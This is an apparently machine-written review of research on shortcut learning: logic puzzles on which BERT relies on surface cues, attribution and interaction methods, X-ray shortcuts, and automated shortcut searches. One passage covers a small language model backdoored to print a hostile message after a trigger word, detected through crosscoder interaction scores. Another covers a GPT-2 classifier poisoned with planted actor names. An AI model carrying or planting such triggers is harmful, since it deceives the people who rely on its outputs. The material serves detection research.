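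Puzzles with up to 80 rules make up 90% of the total. Balancing them required generating 5.6 million puzzles, ten times as many as before. Balancing puzzles with up to 110 rules would have required about 56 million.

On the deepest LP puzzles, BERT scored 68.1% after training on the balanced set, compared with 57.3% after training on the original RP. The network trained on the original RP also did worse on balanced puzzles than on ordinary ones (88.3% against 95.5% at depth 6). Zhang and colleagues say that only reliance on the number of rules can explain this drop. But the network trained on balanced data also did slightly worse on balanced puzzles (94.4% against 97.0%), so balanced puzzles are probably a little harder, and reliance on the number of rules may account for only about two-thirds of the drop.

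Removing several cues at once is more expensive, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose a share p of the puzzles with some combination of cues have true queries. To make half of them false without reducing their number, the share of false ones has to rise from 1 − p to 0.5. That requires a starting pool larger by a factor of at least

k = 0.5 / (1 − p)

For puzzles with 15 facts, k is about 5.5. Adding the branching factor raises it to 20, and adding the number of rules raises it to 55.6. These are minimum figures because they cover one combination of values, and other combinations may be more lopsided.

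### What the experiment leaves open

The calculation shows that removing cues by resampling takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues claim more broadly that removing the cues jointly is infeasible, which is true only if no other method needs less.

The experiment also doesn't identify which combination of cues BERT used. The researchers tested only the number of rules, and balancing it will also have weakened any other cue correlated with it. After this balancing, BERT still got almost a third of the deepest LP puzzles wrong, and nobody knows which cues were responsible. The researchers didn't measure how well the three known cues would predict the answer across all of RP, so we can't tell how much of BERT's 95.5% these cues could explain.

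Finally, the experiment trained the network in only one way, on puzzles and answers alone, with no intermediate steps before the answer. Van den Broeck argued in 2023 that larger networks wouldn't help, because BERT was already 99% accurate on its training distribution. That is a good reason to doubt that more of the same training would work, but it doesn't apply to training that teaches the reasoning steps.

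### Cheaper ways to remove cues

At least one method takes less computation because it avoids generating millions of extra puzzles. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) generated RP puzzles in which half the queries were true by choosing the query last. Their program worked out which adjectives followed from the facts and rules, then picked the query from the true ones with probability 0.5. They did this only to balance the labels, but it also makes the number of facts, the number of rules, the branching factor and every combination of them almost useless for predicting the answer. Whatever the facts and rules are, the query is as likely to be true as false, except in puzzles where every adjective has the same answer.

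Cues that involve the query remain and can be stronger. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) found that the answer in their own RP data had a correlation of 0.277 with the number of rules, but 0.431 with how often the query's adjective occurred in the puzzle. They also found a cue in puzzles balanced by depth in the usual way. The usual method measures the depth of false puzzles by searching backwards from the query. Most of these puzzles run out of new conclusions after a few steps of forward chaining, so a long forward chain suggests a true answer.

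To weaken the cues, Vompa and Tammet made pairs of nearly identical puzzles with opposite answers. They turned a true puzzle into a false one by removing facts or rules until the proof failed, and added others to keep the totals similar. To turn a false puzzle into a true one, they added a rule that completed a proof and removed another rule with the same conclusion. In the combined data, the correlation fell to 0.019 for the number of rules and 0.078 for occurrences of the query.

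These figures are low partly because opposite correlations in the original and added puzzles cancel out. In the added puzzles, the correlation with the number of rules was −0.247, almost the reverse of the original. If a network could distinguish the original puzzles from the added ones, the number of rules would again help it predict the answer. This is a weaker form of the XOR pattern. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that nonlinear models may still find such cues.

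Small transformers were trained on RP and tested on LP. For networks also trained to write out proofs, the paired puzzles raised the accuracy of direct answers, given without a written proof, by an average of 7.1 percentage points on puzzles of the sizes seen in training. Without proof training, the pairs made no clear difference (−0.6 ± 7.8 points). Proof training itself raised accuracy by 18.9 points. With enough layers, direct answers came close to the accuracy of written proofs on LP and on puzzles with more adjectives, but the networks still needed written steps for proofs longer than those in training.

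### Writing out the steps

György and colleagues report the clearest improvement in accuracy across the two sampling methods. They trained a transformer on RP puzzles with written records of forward chaining, which listed the known facts, a rule that applied, the new fact, and so on until the answer. When the network wrote out the steps itself, it scored 100% on RP and 99.9% on LP. The same kind of network trained to answer directly scored lower on both, even though choosing the query last had removed many cues.

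The comparison with BERT's 57.3% isn't exact. The later puzzles were smaller, with at most 20 adjectives and 40 rules, the network was of a different type, and it saw new puzzles throughout training. The 99.9% also covers all depths, not just the deepest puzzles. But the result shows that a network trained only on RP can learn a procedure that works almost perfectly on LP. Each written step only requires the network to find one rule that applies, so it never has to fit a six-step proof into a single pass. The network learned this procedure from demonstrations in the training data, not from the answers alone.

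György and colleagues still object that 99.9% isn't exact, and argue that training on average error is the wrong way to get perfect reasoning. They cite Van den Broeck's finding that a transformer whose initial weights solved a logic problem exactly got worse after ordinary training on examples of it. They blame the usual loss function, which keeps rewarding larger margins even when every answer is already correct.

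Large language models can also solve such puzzles without special training. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M and colleagues, 2025) tested several on SimpleLogic-style puzzles of up to 11 steps. GPT-5, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, scored 100% both with ordinary words and with random strings of characters in place of the adjectives. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% and 65%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. A BERT model trained on 40,000 of the puzzles scored 71% and 61%. The study varied proof length and vocabulary but not the sampling method, so it can't show whether the weaker models relied on the cues that Zhang and colleagues found.

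### Rewarding only the final answer

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to write out reasoning steps without showing it examples. The model writes its own reasoning, and training makes the attempts that end in a correct answer more likely. This might also reinforce shortcuts, since a guess based on the number of rules earns a reward when it is right.

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied this in a simpler puzzle, which gives the links of two separate chains in any order and asks where the chain from a given starting point ends. They proved that a one-layer transformer with simplified attention, rewarded only for the right endpoint, learns to follow the chain link by link, and that this method also works on longer chains. But the training data must include enough easy examples that start near the end of a chain,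 or the network learns almost nothing in any practical amount of time. The proof makes several simplifying assumptions, but their experiments gave similar results without them.

In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models on puzzles designed to block shortcuts. Each puzzle offers several candidate conclusions. The program that generates the puzzles builds a complete proof for each candidate, then breaks all but one of the proofs by removing or reversing a single statement. Since the candidates share facts and rules, the total number of rules can't indicate which one is right.

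The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of the proof's depth. With plain if-then rules the exponent was 1.05, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the training. When the puzzles also used "and", "or", "not" and "for all", the exponent was 2.60, and doubling the depth took about six times as much training. Wang and colleagues conclude that failures on long proofs come from training methods and data, not from a basic limit of transformers. But 90% accuracy is well short of exact reasoning, and it was measured on puzzles generated in the same way as the training data. BERT passed the same kind of test in 2022.

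## What explanations of a trained model reveal and miss

When a dataset contains too many combinations of features to search, investigators can examine the trained model instead. Most tools for this produce attributions, which are scores for how much each part of an input contributed to the model's output. Attributions have exposed several shortcuts that depend on a visible mark. They work less well on shortcuts that depend on a combination of features, because separate scores can't show that two features matter only together.

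### Shapley values

Shapley values are a widely used kind of attribution. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features of one input, and the winnings are the model's output. Let v(S) be the model's average output over examples that share the input's values for the features in the set S. A feature's Shapley value is the change in v when that feature is added to S, averaged over every order in which the features can be added, starting from the empty set.

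Under the XOR rule with two balanced, independent features, the output is 1 when x₁ is present and x₂ is absent. The average output is 0.5 when neither feature is fixed. Fixing one feature leaves the average at 0.5, since neither predicts the output alone, and fixing both raises it to 1. The feature fixed second gets the whole increase of 0.5, so averaging over the two possible orders gives each feature a score of 0.25.

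This is already more than a count of single features can show, since both features get credit. But very different models produce the same two scores:

| | Nothing fixed | x₁ fixed | x₂ fixed | Both fixed | Score of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Redundant | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

In the additive model, each feature raises the output by 0.25 regardless of the other feature's value. In the redundant model, the two features always carry the same information, so either one is enough to determine the output.

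Comparing scores across many inputs gives more information. Under XOR, the presence of x₁ scores +0.25 when x₂ is absent and −0.25 when x₂ is present, whereas in the additive model it always scores +0.25. An investigator who plots the scores of x₁ against x₂ will see the interaction, but must first think to pair those two features. One who averages the scores of x₁ will get zero.

The result also depends on how the tool removes a feature. Many tools replace missing features with a fixed baseline, such as a blank word or a black pixel. Suppose the output is the XOR of two features, both are present, and the baseline is "absent". The output is 0 with neither feature, 1 with only one and 0 with both. Each feature adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second, so both get an average score of zero, although together they determine the output.

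### Interaction terms and their cost

The three models in the table differ in their interaction term, which for two features is

v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅)

where v(∅) is the average output with nothing fixed. The term measures what the two features add together beyond what they add separately. It is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 for XOR, 0 for the additive model and −0.5 for the redundant one.

For a larger group, the term combines the values of v for all its subsets, with alternating signs. In a parity of five balanced features, the term is 0.5 or −0.5 for the whole group and zero for every smaller group. A search limited to groups of four or fewer will find nothing, as it would when counting.

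Calculating every term quickly becomes impossible because n features form 2ⁿ groups, which is about a million for 20 features and more than 10³⁰ for 100. If groups are limited to at most d features, the number grows roughly as n^d, but it is still in the trillions for groups of five in a text of 1,000 words. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that an earlier general framework for interaction scores doesn't scale past about 20 features.

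*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding interactions among about 1,000 input features. In one example, a film review includes the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". SPEX identifies "never" and "fails" as a positive pair, whereas scoring each word separately marks both as positive, even though neither is positive alone.

SPEX runs the model on many copies of the text, each with different words masked, and writes the output as a sum of terms. Each term belongs to a group of words, and its sign depends on whether an odd or even number of them are masked. SPEX assumes that only a few terms are large and that each involves few words, usually fewer than five. It chooses the masks with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, so that each large term leaves a distinctive pattern of sign changes that the program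 can use to identify the words in its group. With the settings in the paper, an input of 1,000 words takes about 38,000 runs of the model.

On long inputs, SPEX predicted the effect of masking random words up to 20% better than methods that score words separately. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among the three sentences people marked as necessary to answer the question.

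Kang and colleagues also used SPEX on a mistake that looks like the result of a shortcut. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. There is no reason to pull the lever, but 92.1% of the time the model rejected the claim that one should not pull it. Shapley values attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction between those two occurrences, "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. This is a single example, and confirming the explanation would require testing the model on reworded versions of the problem.

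SPEX assumes that only a few terms are large, and it can fail when that assumption is wrong. *ProxySPEX* cites evidence that the assumption often holds for transformers, but some simple rules break it. For example, a person would see a rule that applies only when ten particular words are all present as one combination, but writing it as a sum of these terms takes 1,024 equally small ones. SPEX also explains one input at a time, so someone still has to work out whether the interactions in different inputs come from the same rule.

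### Saliency maps on logic gates

A saliency map shows an attribution score for each part of an input, usually as colours over an image. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested 14 methods of producing these scores, using data where they knew which inputs mattered. They built 21 small datasets from AND, OR and XOR gates and added inputs that had no effect on the answer. They trained 404,880 networks, including those retrained to check each method. Their main results cover the original networks that reached perfect accuracy, about 75% of the total.

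One test was whether a method gave every necessary input a higher score than any useless one. With both answers weighted equally, Integrated Gradients, the best method on this test, failed on 26% of examples. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, failed on 45%, and the worst method failed on 53%. No method was fully reliable for any type of gate, and all did poorly on XOR. Some failures may accurately describe the networks, since a network can get every answer right while useless inputs still slightly affect its output.

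Schwenke and Atzmueller define XOR as exactly one input being true, which is the same as parity only when there are two inputs. They conclude that explaining an XOR of n inputs requires scores for groups of n inputs. They also think XOR is rare in practice, because most categories in images and text are closer to combinations of AND and OR. That would help explain why saliency maps are often useful, but they infer XOR's rarity from the general nature of images and language and did not measure it.

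A rule without XOR can be hard to recognise from saliency scores, even if the scores are right. Lexical overlap, for example, is closer to AND, because every word in the hypothesis has to appear in the premise. A perfect saliency map would highlight all of those words, but the investigator would still have to notice that the words in the hypothesis matched words in the premise.

### Marks outside the lungs

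Saliency maps were most successful on X-rays from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many groups reported networks that could detect the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained similar networks on similar data to see what they had learned, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). The 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from one American hospital, while the 408 images showing COVID-19 cases came mostly from journal figures and websites. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the label almost perfectly.

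The networks did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse when tested on images from the other sources. This second drop was less expected because all the Spanish images came from one region. However, the Spanish images without COVID-19 came from a single hospital, while those with it came from several.

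The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the laterality markers, letters that show which side of the body is which. The style of these markers differed between the sources. The maps also picked out arrows from the journal figures, the edges of the images, and the diaphragm. DeGrave and colleagues then trained a generative network to make negative images look positive, and the reverse. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added and removed markers and altered the borders.

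The researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image to confirm that the classifiers used them. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided the odds for the positive image by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. In another test, moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

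This investigation worked because the marks were easy to see, a person could tell they were unrelated to the disease, and the researchers could move them. It also showed why testing at a new hospital isn't enough. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from either collection. If such a feature is correlated with the disease in the same way at both hospitals, a network that relies on it will still pass the test.

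### When nobody knows what to look for

DeGrave and colleagues started without a list of shortcuts, but the images they examined contained the marks. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well explanations work when an investigator may not have an image containing the shortcut. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in a single category of training images. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

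They first checked that the networks used the signals. They took images that a network had placed in other categories, added the signal, and measured how often the network switched to the category paired with that signal. A network counted as using a shortcut if it switched more than 85% of the time. Normal networks trained for comparison switched less than 10% of the time.

The researchers then tested attributions and two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how sensitive a network is to a concept that the user defines with examples, and training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced an answer. When the researchers knew the signal and gave the network images containing it, attributions and concept activation detected the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. When the images did not contain the signal, no method could reliably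 distinguish a network that used a shortcut from a normal one. Attributions also highlighted the signal for networks that did not use it.

People using the explanations had similar difficulties. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the explanations helped participants who had not been warned about possible spurious signals. For participants who had been warned, the study found evidence of a benefit only from concept activation, and only when the signal was visible.

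*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown spurious correlations. It also compares explanations of networks that use a spurious signal with those of networks that don't. Someone checking a single network usually has no clean network to compare it with, and training one is difficult without knowing what to remove from the data.

### A signal that nobody could locate

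Networks can detect information in medical images that even experts can't see. Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. But in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, and reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays. The networks also worked on images from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data. AUCs were 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

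To explain this, the researchers tested whether simpler information could predict race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, breast density 0.54, and the diagnoses in the two X-ray collections 0.61 and 0.57. A logistic regression using age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Given the same information, two nonlinear methods, a random forest and XGBoost, each reached 0.64. Both can use interactions between these recorded factors, so a hidden combination of them is unlikely to be the explanation.

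Disease may still play some part. When the researchers trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUC fell to 0.75. Balancing the data may also have left fewer images for training, so it is uncertain how much of the drop is due to disease.

Changing the images did not isolate the signal that networks used to identify race either. Networks still identified Black patients with AUCs of about 0.95 after the brightest pixels were clipped to remove information about bone density. They also performed well on images filtered to keep only fine detail, including some that the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise as X-rays. Blurring reduced the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72, and adding noise reduced it to between 0.74 and 0.80. Networks did better than chance even on images of 4 by 4 pixels.

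The team also could not locate the signal in one part of the image. They divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares, and removing any one square made little difference. In most cases, a network given only one square did almost as well as one given the whole image. Covering the regions that saliency maps had highlighted lowered the AUC, but it stayed at 0.67 or above.

These results are evidence against a rule that combines distant parts of the image as parity does, because hiding any part would reduce such a rule's accuracy to chance. They seem to fit the redundant model better, in which many regions carry much the same information. The pixels within each region could still interact, and covering whole squares wouldn't reveal that. A signal can therefore be hard to identify because it is spread out and repeated, whether or not it also depends on interactions between pixels.

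Other studies found weaker signals. An earlier study of 1,296 chest X-rays from one institution reported an AUC of 0.66, and Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the training method may explain the difference. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted race from heart ultrasound videos less accurately than age and sex, and that the race predictions did not carry over well to another institution. Its experiments suggested that the networks predicted race through known factors that differ between racial groups. That may be true of heart ultrasound but not of the X-ray results, for which Gichoya and colleagues tested several such factors.

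### Localised and diffuse cues

The networks in the X-ray study learned to predict race because the researchers trained them to. A network trained to diagnose disease might not use the same information. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method for testing whether a network relies on such information when nobody can see the cue. The investigator has to suspect a particular attribute, such as sex, and have it recorded for each image, but doesn't need to know how it appears in the image.

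OSCAR compares the network under test with one trained for the same task on data balanced by sex and another trained to predict sex. For each network, it divides every image into regions, ranks them by attribution score, and takes each region's median rank over the test images. It then removes whatever the balanced network's ranking can predict from the rankings of the tested network and the sex predictor, and correlates what remains. A high partial correlation means that the tested network differs from the balanced one by giving more weight to the regions that predict sex.

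The researchers created a strong shortcut in CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, by making nearly all the blond people women and nearly all the others men. They did the same in CheXpert, a standard dataset of chest X-rays, by linking fluid around the lungs to female patients. Only 50 of the 10,000 training images in each set broke the pattern. The partial correlations were between 0.85 and 0.97 for the photographs and between 0.76 and 0.92 for the X-rays. In brain scans with a similar link between sex and Alzheimer's disease, the correlation was 0.89.

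When the researchers added more exceptions to the training data, the correlation became negative for the photographs but moved towards zero for the X-rays. They think this is because gender cues in the photographs were concentrated in areas such as the lower face, while sex cues in the X-rays seemed to be spread over the image, perhaps partly because of shadows from breast tissue. They say this isn't certain, and one of the two types of network they tested showed more localised cues in the X-rays.

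Knowing the regions helped much more when the cue was localised. The team reduced the weight of the suspect regions in the trained networks and increased the weight of regions linked to the task. This changed the accuracy for the worst combination of label and sex as follows:

| Network | Photographs | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 20.8% → 74.8% | 25.9% → 30.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 17.2% → 38.0% | 34.6% → 33.4% |

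Fluid around the lungs doesn't always appear in the same place, which may also have limited the gains on X-rays.

Achara and colleagues also found that a network can contain information about sex without relying on it. A simple classifier predicted sex from the internal features of the biased ResNet-50 trained on X-rays, with an AUC of 0.924. The AUC was almost the same for the balanced network, at 0.909, although that network's worst-group accuracy was much higher.

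OSCAR's evidence is still indirect, because two networks can use the same region for different reasons. It also requires images that line up with each other, and any faults in the attribution method carry over to its results.

### Shortcut circuits in a text classifier

Attributions connect a network's output to its input without showing what happens in between. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used it to study a planted shortcut in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which they had trained to classify film reviews.

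Researchers inserted one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. The names appeared in only about 0.3% of the training reviews, but they had a large effect on the network's accuracy. On positive test reviews, accuracy fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the name from the negative training reviews. On negative test reviews, it fell from 70% to 33% with the name from the positive ones.

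The researchers used path patching to find which parts of the network were responsible. They ran the network on a review containing the planted name and on a copy with a neutral name. In the first run, they then replaced one component's output with its output from the neutral run and measured how much the prediction changed. The most important components were an early layer, which seems to retrieve information linked to the name, and a few attention heads near the end of the network. Attention heads pass information between words, and these passed the associated label to the position where the network makes its prediction.

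These components accounted for much of the shortcut. The researchers gave the network reviews with random names, but replaced the activity in these components with the activity that the name from the negative reviews had produced there. This reproduced 57% of the name's effect on accuracy for positive reviews and 69% for negative ones. With the attention heads switched off, a misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points instead of 30, and accuracy on the original reviews changed by less than one point.

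Path patching compares the planted name with a neutral one, so finding the circuit required knowing the shortcut. Eshuijs and colleagues then used what they learned to design an attribution method that doesn't need this knowledge. It finds attention heads that push strongly towards one label and traces their effect back to individual words. On reviews without planted names, it highlighted sentiment words such as "good" and ratings such as "4/10". A person would still have to decide which of these are shortcuts.

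In the rating, the method also gave "10" a higher score than "4", because the rating's meaning is clear only after both numbers. A shortcut based on two distant words might therefore appear as a high score for the later word and a low score for the earlier one. The researchers warn of a related problem, in which a network gathers information from a whole sentence at its final full stop and the method credits the full stop. They tested only planted names, so other shortcuts may work differently inside the network.

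### Interactions between learned features

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) looks for combinations among features the network has learned, so researchers don't have to choose a list of words or pixels. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the first network's activity across many layers as a combination of a few learned features at a time. People can often interpret these features, but a list of active features doesn't show how they affect each other.

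For each neuron and input, the paper's measure finds the crosscoder feature that contributes most and treats the other features' contributions as interactions. The computation required grows linearly with the number of features, whereas for the Shapley-based measure used for comparison it grows exponentially. The measure needs less computation because it is a rough approximation. A high value doesn't prove that two features form a combination like XOR, since their contributions to the neuron may simply add up.

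One experiment measured how much of the computation in TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories, depended on several features at once. With only the largest feature at each neuron, an ordinary crosscoder retained about 10% of the performance it had with all its features, while one trained to keep interactions between features low retained about 60%. How many features interact therefore depends partly on how one describes the network.

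The researchers also examined a version of the model trained to print a hostile message repeatedly after a trigger word. The trigger had unusually high interaction scores, although the crosscoder's training data had never included it. The researchers therefore didn't need to know the trigger beforehand, but they did need to give the model text that contained it. Unknown shortcuts are easier to find in this respect, because the training data already include examples that fit them. But the scores don't separate shortcuts from legitimate combinations such as "not good", and the paper tested only small models and covered only one type of layer in detail.

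## Automated searches for unknown shortcuts

People who use an explanation of a trained model usually have to spot the shortcut themselves, in a highlighted image or a list of words. Automated searches examine a whole dataset, or test a whole model, without that step. Some return a rule that a person can read. Others only warn that a shortcut is present. These require fewer assumptions about the shortcut's form, but someone still has to work out what it is.

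### Rules from a learned grammar

Counting single words can't reveal a pattern such as "the hypothesis swaps the subject of the premise for its opposite". Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, searched for such patterns with a program that learns a grammar from the dataset's sentences. The grammar is a set of rules for building sentences out of phrases and phrases out of words, and each rule has a probability. Without using the sentences' labels, the program adjusts these probabilities to make the grammar as likely as possible to produce the sentences. It then finds the most probable way to build each sentence, which gives a tree with words at the ends of the branches.

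Every complete branch of a tree is a candidate feature. The program scores each one by its mutual information with the label:

I(Z; Y) = Σ p(z, y) log [ p(z, y) / ( p(z) × p(y) ) ]

Here z is 1 if the phrase occurs in an example and 0 if it doesn't, y is the label, and the sum covers every combination of z and y. The logarithm is the PMI used for ranking words, so mutual information is an average of PMI. A phrase that occurs only once gets a low score, even though it always appears with the same label.

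For sentence pairs, the grammar builds both sentences at once. A branch can end in "man/woman" if the premise has "man" where the hypothesis has "woman", or in an empty slot and a word if the hypothesis adds that word. Many patterns that span both sentences therefore become single features. In SNLI, 1,235 examples swapped a subject in this way, and 91% of them were contradictions. Examples with an added adjective, such as "tall" or "sad", were labelled neutral 72% of the time.

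The search also found patterns in single texts. In IMDb film reviews, one symbol of the grammar covered ratings in several forms, including "4/10", letter grades and stars. Negative reviews were almost three times as likely as positive ones to mention the film's length. In a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, "the film" suggested a subjective sentence and "his wife" an objective one, because the subjective sentences came from reviews and the objective ones from plot summaries.

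A person still has to decide which of these patterns are shortcuts. Swapping "man" for "woman" often produces a contradiction, so a model that detects the swap may be doing the intended task.

The method is also slow for long texts. The time for a pair grows with the cube of each sentence's length, so doubling both lengths multiplies the time by 64. Friedman and colleagues used only pairs whose sentence lengths, in words, had a product below 225. This kept about 80% of SNLI.

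More importantly, the program scores each branch separately. It can find a combination that the grammar joins into one branch. But if the label is the XOR of two balanced phrases in different parts of a sentence, each phrase has zero mutual information with the label. *Shortcut learning in geometric knot classification* (2026) scored geometric measurements of knots in the same way, and warns that a low score "does not rule out additional complex shortcuts".

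### Rules written by a language model

*UNMASK* uses a language model instead of a grammar to propose features, each written as a one-line Python test. It produced 625 candidates from 5,000 MultiNLI examples shown without their labels. Removing duplicates and faulty tests left 172.

A statistical filter then kept the candidates that were significantly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. Its correction for multiple tests limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted features, which is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. Further filters removed features that were too common or too weakly predictive, and merged those that tended to occur together. Ten features remained, including three versions of lexical overlap and several kinds of negation.

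GPT-4o edited examples to remove one of these features without changing the correct label, and a second language model checked the edits. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the label. If an edit lowers the classifier's probability for the label associated with the feature, the classifier was probably using that feature. This test confirmed nine of the ten features on BERT and six on RoBERTa, a similar network with stronger pretraining. For example, removing an overlap feature lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 percentage points.

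The feature most strongly associated with a label failed the test on both networks. It required "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. *UNMASK* presents this as evidence that networks don't necessarily rely on a strongly correlated feature. But removing the feature changed the probability by an average of 7.4 points, more than removing some of the confirmed features did. It occurred in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

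One confirmed feature is an XOR that is true when exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere", and 73% of the examples that fit it were contradictions. The search could find this rule because the language model proposed the whole combination as a single feature, and that feature correlates with the label.

The filter does not reward a rule for being almost complete. If the label were the parity of three balanced features and the language model proposed the parity of two of them, the filter would discard the proposal without indicating that only one feature was missing, so the model would have to propose all three at once. The search also cannot find shortcuts based on topic or style, as the paper acknowledges, because nobody can write them as a short test.

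Researchers can also use the confirmed features to retrain a classifier. The most successful method on HANS paired the main network with a small model that received only those features, which made the main network less likely to learn them. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose by 12.58 points to 65.0%, and its accuracy on MultiNLI changed by no more than 1.2 points. BERT still got about a third of the HANS pairs wrong, so it probably still relied partly on overlap.

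On two sentiment datasets, the edits confirmed none of the features tested (five on SST-2 and eight on IMDb). *UNMASK* treats this as the correct result, since words such as "stupid" express the sentiment that the task measures. However, an edit that removes "stupid" has to keep the review negative, so the edited review will often contain another negative word. A classifier that only adds up positive and negative words could therefore pass this test. The result suggests that the classifiers don't depend on the particular words in each list, but it provides little evidence about how they use sentiment words in general.

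The comparison with simple counting was more favourable to *UNMASK*. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the ten words with the highest PMI were all insults. The ten features from *UNMASK* included words for six of the eight identity groups that people had labelled by hand, such as Muslims and Black people. One of the ten features failed a stricter test of reliance. Retraining BERT's last layer with the other nine raised accuracy for its worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier work had reached 70.1% using the hand-made labels.

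The search can also return nothing. In one part of RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers from language models, none of the 95 candidates passed the filter. According to the paper, this could mean either that there was no surface pattern or that there was one that the tests couldn't express.

### A weak network as a warning

Researchers can search for shortcuts without proposing rules first by training a network that is too limited to do the real task. In *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2023) argue that hard problems are unlikely to have trivial solutions. So if a weak network does nearly as well as a strong one, the dataset probably contains a shortcut.

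One test of this used handwritten digits. With ordinary digits, a linear classifier scored 90.8% and a 56-layer network 99.6%. When colour also indicated the digit, they scored 97.0% and 99.9%. The narrower gap correctly indicated a shortcut, since the deep network trained on coloured digits got only 38.4% of the ordinary ones right. The sign was clearer on photographs in 200 categories, where giving each category its own texture raised the weak network's score from 8.5% to 70.1%.

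A weak network can also indicate which examples contain the shortcut. Dagaev and colleagues took all 45 pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and added a cue to 30% of the images in each class. The cue was either a short coloured line in the corner or faint noise. When they trained the strong network, they gave each image a weight of

1 − (the weak network's probability for the correct label)

so images that the weak network found easy counted for little. From these weights alone, a classifier could tell which images contained the cue with 90 to 92% accuracy. When the weights came from a strong network, the figure was 70%, the same as one would get by assuming that no image contained the cue.

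The method's weakness is its assumption that, in the paper's words, "all shortcuts are simple". Every weak network in these experiments was a linear classifier, even those with an extra layer, because they had no nonlinear step between layers. A linear classifier can't represent XOR, so it would not detect an XOR shortcut between two balanced pixels.

One could use a slightly stronger network, but it might also learn part of the real task. In the parity data described earlier, where a four-bit parity was a shortcut for a ten-bit one, the right network would be able to learn the four-bit parity but not the ten-bit one. Nobody would know those numbers in advance for real data, and Dagaev and colleagues say no procedure guarantees a suitable choice.

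### Shared directions in a trained network

*ShortcutProbe* starts from the mistakes of a trained network. For example, the network might correctly label a waterbird over water but also label a landbird over water as a waterbird. The two pictures probably share something that led to both labels, and the method searches for it in the numbers that the network passes to its last layer.

The program learns a few directions in the space of these numbers. It takes pictures of different classes that received the same prediction and keeps only the part of each picture's list that lies along those directions. It adjusts the directions until this part is enough to produce the network's original prediction. It then retrains the last layer to classify the full lists correctly but the extracted parts poorly.

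By the last layer, a network has computed the combinations of pixels it uses. A nonlinear shortcut may therefore be a single direction in that layer, and the search could find it even if no one had proposed it. But the search outputs only a set of numbers, and a person can't tell from them that the direction represents, for example, water.

Retraining raised accuracy on the worst group from 80.3% to 90.8% on Waterbirds, from 45.6% to 83.4% on CelebA and from 22.0% to 75.0% on the CheXpert X-rays. A simpler method, which retrained the last layer on held-out data with only the class labels, reached 90.3%, 72.2% and 72.7%, so much of the gain may not come from finding shortcuts. *ShortcutProbe* also reports that random directions gave some improvement on CheXpert, so better accuracy is weak evidence that the directions describe the shortcut.

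The method also needs the network to make mistakes that reveal the shortcut. It gave little improvement on Waterbirds when its examples came from the training set, because the network already classified most of those correctly. If a shortcut also agreed with the label in every held-out example, no mistake would reveal it.

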